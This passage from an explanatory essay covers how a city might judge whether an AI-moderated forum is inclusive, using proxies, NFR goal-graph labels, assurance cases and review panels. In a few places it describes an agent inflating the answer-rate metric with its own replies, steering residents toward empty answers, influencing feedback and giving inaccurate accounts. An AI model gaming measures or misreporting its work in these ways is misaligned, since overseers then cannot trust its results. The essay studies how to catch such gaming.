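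The council's minimum of 70 per cent for the forum's answer rate already mildly limits the incentive to raise the rate, since nobody gains anything by going from 71 to 90 per cent. A bonus for every extra point would remove that limit.

The city can also have an employee call 100 newcomers and ask what happened after their first post, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Percentages estimated from the calls would have a standard error of up to 5 points, and the unhappiest people may not pick up. However, even from a few conversations, the employee could learn that newcomers found the replies empty, which the answer rate cannot show. An employee should make the calls instead of the agent, because an agent that asks for feedback can also influence it. Asking what happened next is more informative than asking whether newcomers were satisfied, since people can approve of conversations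 that disempower them.

### When an imperfect proxy is still worth using

A council member who abandoned the numbers after so many failures and relied on the two employees' impression of the forum would still be using a proxy. That impression depends on which threads the employees happen to open and whose complaints they remember. Without a record, nobody can tell how large its errors are or whether they are getting worse.

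The case for measurement is strongest when the proxy's errors are moderate and independent of the goal, because choosing the option with the higher score then improves the goal on average, as the example of the twenty drafts shows. The gold score rose at first in the experiments of both Gao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, which partly supports this. An imperfect proxy can therefore be useful if someone optimizes it only lightly and watches for the point where higher scores stop improving the goal.

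How often the proxy is wrong by an enormous amount also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed a model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, they found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if enormous errors are more common than enormous successes (the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. An agent that gives anti-poverty grants to the projects with the largest reported gains could then fund mostly projects whose gains were mistyped or falsely reported, even if the average report were accurate.

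These arguments come from simple models and language-model experiments, not from comparing cities that measure with cities that don't. There is also some evidence for overall judgement, because in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges without a rubric noticed a decline that they missed when they used one. But the researchers collected those judgements systematically and counted them, so the result doesn't support relying on unrecorded impressions. The two employees could do the same by giving an overall rating to a random sample of threads each month before looking at the indicators.

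The answer rate failed because the software counted replies that the agent could write itself. The rate would be useful again if the software counted only residents' replies, as the definition requires. The agent could still prompt residents to leave one-word answers, so someone would have to read a sample of the replies.

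## Combining the evidence into a verdict

Suppose the city has corrected its software so that only residents' replies count as answers, and another quarter has ended (these figures are also invented). Residents answered 78 per cent of first posts within 48 hours, above the council's floor of 70 per cent. People were 6 percentage points more likely to stop posting after a hostile reply than after an ordinary one. The limit is 5 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 3 to 9, so the true figure may be within the limit. Participation by district is harder to judge, because 45 per cent of posters declined to say where they live. Depending on where those people live, the least active district's posting rate could be from 0.3 to 0.8 times the city's, and the floor is 0.5.

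The council wants to know whether the discussion was inclusive. Of its three results, one is good, one is probably bad, and one could be either.

### From findings to labels

The NFR framework has a procedure for this situation. A developer draws a graph with the main softgoal at the top, its parts below and possible design choices at the bottom, then uses the choices to work out whether the softgoals are met. An evaluator can use the same kind of graph with findings in place of design choices.

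Each line, or link, in the graph shows how the lower item bears on the upper one. *Evaluating Goal Achievement in Enterprise Modeling* (Horkoff and Yu, 2009) distinguishes links by the strength of the evidence. A make link means the lower item is enough to satisfice the softgoal, and a break link means it is enough to deny it. Help and hurt links count for or against the softgoal but are not enough to decide it. One item can have links to several softgoals. For example, in the graphs for AI agents in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yijun Yu, 2026), restricting the files, commands and websites an agent can use contributes strongly to security and safety but somewhat reduces capability.

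The evaluator labels the findings first and then carries the labels upwards.

| Link | Label of the softgoal if the finding is true | Label if the finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Satisficed | Denied |
| Help | Weakly satisficed | Weakly denied |
| Hurt | Weakly denied | Weakly satisficed |
| Break | Denied | Weakly satisficed |

The bottom right cell is only "weakly satisficed" because ruling out a problem is only weak evidence that the goal is met. Suppose residents suspect that the agent deletes posts by immigrants, which would be enough to deny that the forum is inclusive. If an audit finds that it doesn't, that finding only slightly supports the claim that the forum is inclusive.

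The top right cell is more doubtful. An enthusiastic report from an outside inspector might be enough to show that newcomers feel welcome, but the lack of one wouldn't show that they don't. Supakkul's *Label Propagation* describes software that lets the user treat such cases under either a closed-world assumption, which takes the graph to be complete, or an open-world assumption, which allows for support missing from the graph. In Supakkul's example, a denied item leaves the softgoal above it unknown under the open-world setting. An evaluator should normally prefer that setting, since nobody can list in advance everything that might show a forum to be inclusive.

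### Where the rule stops

When a softgoal needs all of its parts, the framework joins them with an AND link. Tran and Chung (1998), in *A CASE Tool for the Non-Functional Requirements Framework*, compare this to a chain that is as strong as its weakest link. If we rank the labels from denied through weakly denied and weakly satisficed to satisficed, the label of the whole is

$$L = \min(L_1, L_2, \dots, L_n).$$

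If any one part would do, an OR link takes the maximum instead. The city's definition treats its three parts as separate conditions, so AND is the right link. Answers to newcomers are satisficed and hostility is weakly denied. The label $x$ for the districts is unknown, but we can try every possibility:

$$\min(\text{satisficed}, \text{weakly denied}, x) = \begin{cases} \text{denied} & \text{if } x \text{ is denied} \\ \text{weakly denied} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

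The verdict on the forum is therefore weakly denied or worse, and better data on the districts could lower it but not raise it. If hostility had been satisficed, the verdict would have depended entirely on the districts, and the city would have had to report "not determined".

That calculation is mechanical, but it starts from the label for hostility, which no rule produced. Three findings bear on that label. The hostile share stayed at 5 per cent, which is favourable. The other two findings are unfavourable. Departures differed by 6 points, and when an employee phoned 60 residents who had stopped posting, 14 said they had left because of how others treated them.

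Horkoff and Yu collect such labels in a "label bag" and give rules for resolving the simple cases. A single label becomes the result. If all the labels point the same way and at least one has full strength, the result has full strength. A person has to decide when the labels conflict, as they do here, or when several labels are all weak. Weak labels need a decision even if they agree, because three weak reasons may add up to a strong one or may be the same reason counted three times. Scores from two model judges that share their errors are closer to the same reason counted twice.

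The city's reviewer chooses "weakly denied". She gives the hostile share little weight because it doesn't measure whether anyone left, and she doesn't choose "denied" because the interval for departures includes values the council accepts. Another reviewer could disagree, and could use her stated reasons to identify exactly which judgment they dispute.

Developers using the framework are supposed to record their reasons in the same way, as claims attached to the graph. In the credit card example from *The NFR Framework in Action*, two design choices improve response time and a third, checking every request against eligibility rules, worsens it. The developer could label response time satisficed, denied or something in between. She chooses satisficed, based on a claim that optimised checking will not slow the system much. Anyone can test that claim later, but the procedure doesn't require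 it. Tran and Chung describe a stricter rule, in which the least favourable contribution also determines the label when separate contributions are combined. Under that rule, response time could not have been labelled satisficed. An evaluator who reports a label should therefore also report which rule produced it.

People may also hesitate to apply a rule they have accepted. The credit card system's overall performance needs both a good response time and economical use of storage space, and the developer's choices deny the second. Under the AND rule, performance therefore can't be labelled satisficed, but the chapter leaves it unlabelled, explaining that some of the open labels need more information or depend on resolving conflicts. A council that has paid for an agent will also be tempted not to apply its own rule.

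*An Approach for Evaluating Softgoals Using Weight* proposes numerical weights as another way to resolve conflicts in graphs of this kind. The evaluator then sets the weights once instead of deciding each conflict separately, and outsiders can check that decision more easily. For the forum, weights make sense only among the findings on a single part, such as hostility, because the parts are separate conditions.

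### What happened when people used the procedure

Horkoff and Yu developed their interactive version while working with organisations whose goals were hard to define. One was a charity that counselled young people by telephone and was considering text messages or an online chat room. The distance of a chat room can be comforting, but counsellors can't hear the caller's tone, and strangers can read the advice. The analysts identified 63 actors and 405 possibly relevant dependencies between them, too many to trace by eye. Horkoff and Yu preferred human judgement to full automation because such graphs are always incomplete, and people can supply what is missing. They reported that the procedure led people to improve the graph, ask more questions and understand the organisation better.

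A later test only partly supports this. In *Interactive Goal Model Analysis Applied* (Horkoff, Yu and Ghose, 2010), ten students answered questions about goal graphs, five using the procedure and five however they liked. The five who used the procedure made 3 changes to their graphs in total, while the others made 99, or 30 excluding one student who redrew much of a graph before starting. The two groups asked similar numbers of questions about the subject (18 and 24). Seven of the ten said they understood the graph and its subject better afterwards, and this benefit did not depend on the procedure.

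The procedure did make people more thorough and more consistent. Students without it often followed the links for only one step, or overlooked another actor's contribution entirely. One student accepted weakly satisfied parts as enough for an AND link, and elsewhere in the same graph treated a necessary part as optional. In a separate study, a team designing a software tool had useful arguments about the points that required judgement. When the team had to label "flexibility", its members found they had meant slightly different things by it.

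Some students trusted the graph too much. One accepted a label, saying "it's telling me that it's weakly satisfied". Another, asked to judge whether a conference would be fun, couldn't see how the three items linked to that softgoal related to fun, but answered "unknown" without correcting the links. The study had ten students, and one of the procedure's inventors was present at every session, so we can't tell how large any of these effects are. The study still gives the city a reason to use the procedure as a checklist, so that nobody forgets the quiet district, and to have people write down their reasons before they see the label at the top.

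### Arguing the case and recording the doubts

A label shows how strong the evidence is but very little about why. Safety engineers explain their reasoning in an assurance case, which they write to convince a regulator that a railway or a reactor is acceptable. An assurance case is a structured argument that starts from a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also states the assumptions and known doubts. The top claim can be ethical, such as that a system treats people fairly.

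For the first part of the city's definition, the claim is that newcomers usually hear from a neighbour, and the evidence is the answer rate of 78 per cent. Some replies may be empty, so readers checked 200 of them and found 12 with no content, or 6 per cent. Excluding empty replies at that rate reduces the answer rate to about 73 per cent. Even at the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for empty replies, about 9 per cent, the answer rate would be just under 71 per cent, so the claim would still hold. The graph alone shows only "satisficed", not how close the result was.

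A claim about fairness needs more steps. Suppose the city wants to show that the agent is fair to residents whatever language they write in. One of the smaller claims is that it wrongly hides posts equally often in every language, and the evidence is that employees restored 4 per cent of the hidden posts in each of the four main languages. But the two employees who checked the posts read only two of the languages well, and when in doubt they leave a post hidden. When fluent readers recheck 100 hidden posts in each language, they find about 5 mistakes in each language the employees know well and 16 in each of the others. The restoration rates were equal because the employees had missed most of the mistakes in the languages they read badly.

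Critics of assurance cases object that they invite confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is fair will look for evidence that it is, and will probably stop at the equal restoration rates. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft shows that this danger is real. In 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

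Defenders reply that a written argument gives an opponent something definite to attack, and that the method can require the writer to state what would defeat each claim and someone else to look for it. This is a good answer if the second person is independent and has the time and data to find problems. If the supplier writes both the claims and the doubts, the doubts will tend to be ones it can already answer. The alternative methods can have the same bias. An evaluator who draws a goal graph can leave out an awkward finding, and a missing link is harder to notice than a missing step in an argument.

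The city could sensibly use both. The graph covers the whole definition on one page, and a short argument supports each label that affects the result.

### Who gives the verdict, and what to do with disagreement

The supplier shouldn't give the verdict, and neither should the agent, whose account may be wrong in the way the AI Village's emails were. The two employees can supply evidence, but the result affects them. The council has the authority to set the standard and decide what happens to the agent, but it isn't neutral, because it bought the agent and residents use the forum to criticise the council. The city can have a small panel from outside the forum's administration assign the labels and publish them with its reasons before the council decides whether to keep the agent, change it or accept the shortfall for another quarter. The panel's labels describe only the state of the forum,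 so the agent's conduct and contribution need separate verdicts.

Suppose two of the panel's three members label hostility "weakly denied", and the third labels it "denied" because she gives more weight to the 14 residents who left. The panel should publish both labels with the reasons and work out whether the disagreement changes the verdict. Here it does, because under the AND rule her label makes the verdict for the whole forum "denied". A disagreement over whether answers to newcomers were "satisficed" or "weakly satisficed" would not have changed the verdict. Readers can then tell which disagreements are worth the council's time. Averaging the three opinions or taking a majority vote without explaining it would lose this information.

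"Not determined" also needs an explanation, because the remedy depends on the cause. Horkoff and Yu distinguish a softgoal with no label, one with evidence whose effect is unknown, and one where evidence of roughly equal strength conflicts. If nobody asked about districts, the city has to start asking. If 45 per cent of posters declined to answer, the city has evidence it can't interpret, and it might send a short survey to a random sample of those who declined. If two good surveys contradict each other, a third may not help, and the panel has to find out why they differ.

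The council should decide beforehand what happens to the agent while any part of the goal is labelled "not determined". Otherwise, whoever benefits from delay has a reason to leave the data uncollected. For example, the council could let the agent continue for two quarters, then treat any part still undetermined as not met when deciding whether to renew the contract. The published label should still be "not determined", because the contract rule is not evidence of how the district is doing.

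### When the meaning of the value has changed

If everybody accepts the findings and the labels but many residents still reject the verdict, the definition may no longer match what people mean by the word. Suppose the forum meets every condition two years from now, and a disability group points out that its members can't follow threads of 300 posts. Nobody insults them, and they get answers when they write, but the discussion is over by the time they have understood it. Few people thought of this as a question of inclusiveness when the city wrote its definition. After some months of argument, most residents and council members do. Gallie expected changing circumstances to modify a contested concept unpredictably, so a definition that the city could never revise would slowly stop measuring the value.

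The supplier may use the same argument. After the quarter in which departures exceeded the limit, it proposes to count a reply as hostile only if the reply insults someone by name, because people's understanding of hostility has changed, it says. Under this definition, the difference in departures drops from 6 points to 4, and the forum passes the hostility test.

To tell the two proposals apart, it is more useful to ask what the reason for each change is, and whether it would have persuaded anyone before the results came out, than to ask whether the change raises or lowers the score. A council member who never wanted the agent could propose stricter conditions just to make it fail, and a change that helps the agent may be right, such as no longer counting a post in which a woman reports a slur as hostile. The disability group can describe people whom the old definition overlooked, and their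 complaint would be just as good if the forum had failed. To justify its change, the supplier would have to find residents who don't mind insults that don't name them.

Another test is whether the supplier applies its new definition consistently. Someone who sincerely believes that only insults by name are hostile should want the same rule applied to last year's human moderators. If the supplier wants the new definition for the agent and the old one for the moderators, it is changing the definition to suit the result. The council can also reduce the pressure to do this by applying a revised definition only from the next period onwards and judging the quarter that has just ended by the definition in force at the time.

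None of these tests is conclusive, because a clever advocate can find a principled reason for almost anything. But they force the advocate to give that reason in public, where residents who disagree can answer it.

### Keeping the scores comparable

After the city revises its definition of hostility, the old and new scores measure different things, so it needs a way to connect them. If it has kept the posts, it can score the same quarters under both definitions. Suppose that from the third quarter the city also counts mocking someone's poor grammar or spelling as hostile, because residents have come to see this as a way of telling people they don't belong.

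| Share of hostile exchanges | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| New definition | 7% | 9% | +2 points |

A newspaper comparing the two published figures would report a rise from 5 to 9 per cent. Two of those four points come from the new definition, which also adds 2 points when applied to the second quarter. The other two come from a real increase in mockery, which the old definition would have missed.

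The table also shows why the city can't convert old scores by adding a fixed 2 points. That would work only if mockery always made up the same share of exchanges, and here that share doubled in a single quarter. For earlier years, the city has to rescore the stored posts, or at least a random sample of them, as it does when it changes the model judge.

Some evidence can't be rescored. For example, the city can't go back and ask last year's residents whether they could follow long threads. When the city rewords a survey question, it can ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one for one or two quarters. The difference between the halves estimates the effect of the wording during those quarters. If the question is entirely new, the city should mark a break in the series on its charts and start again from there, even though the council will have to wait several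 quarters before it can talk about a trend.
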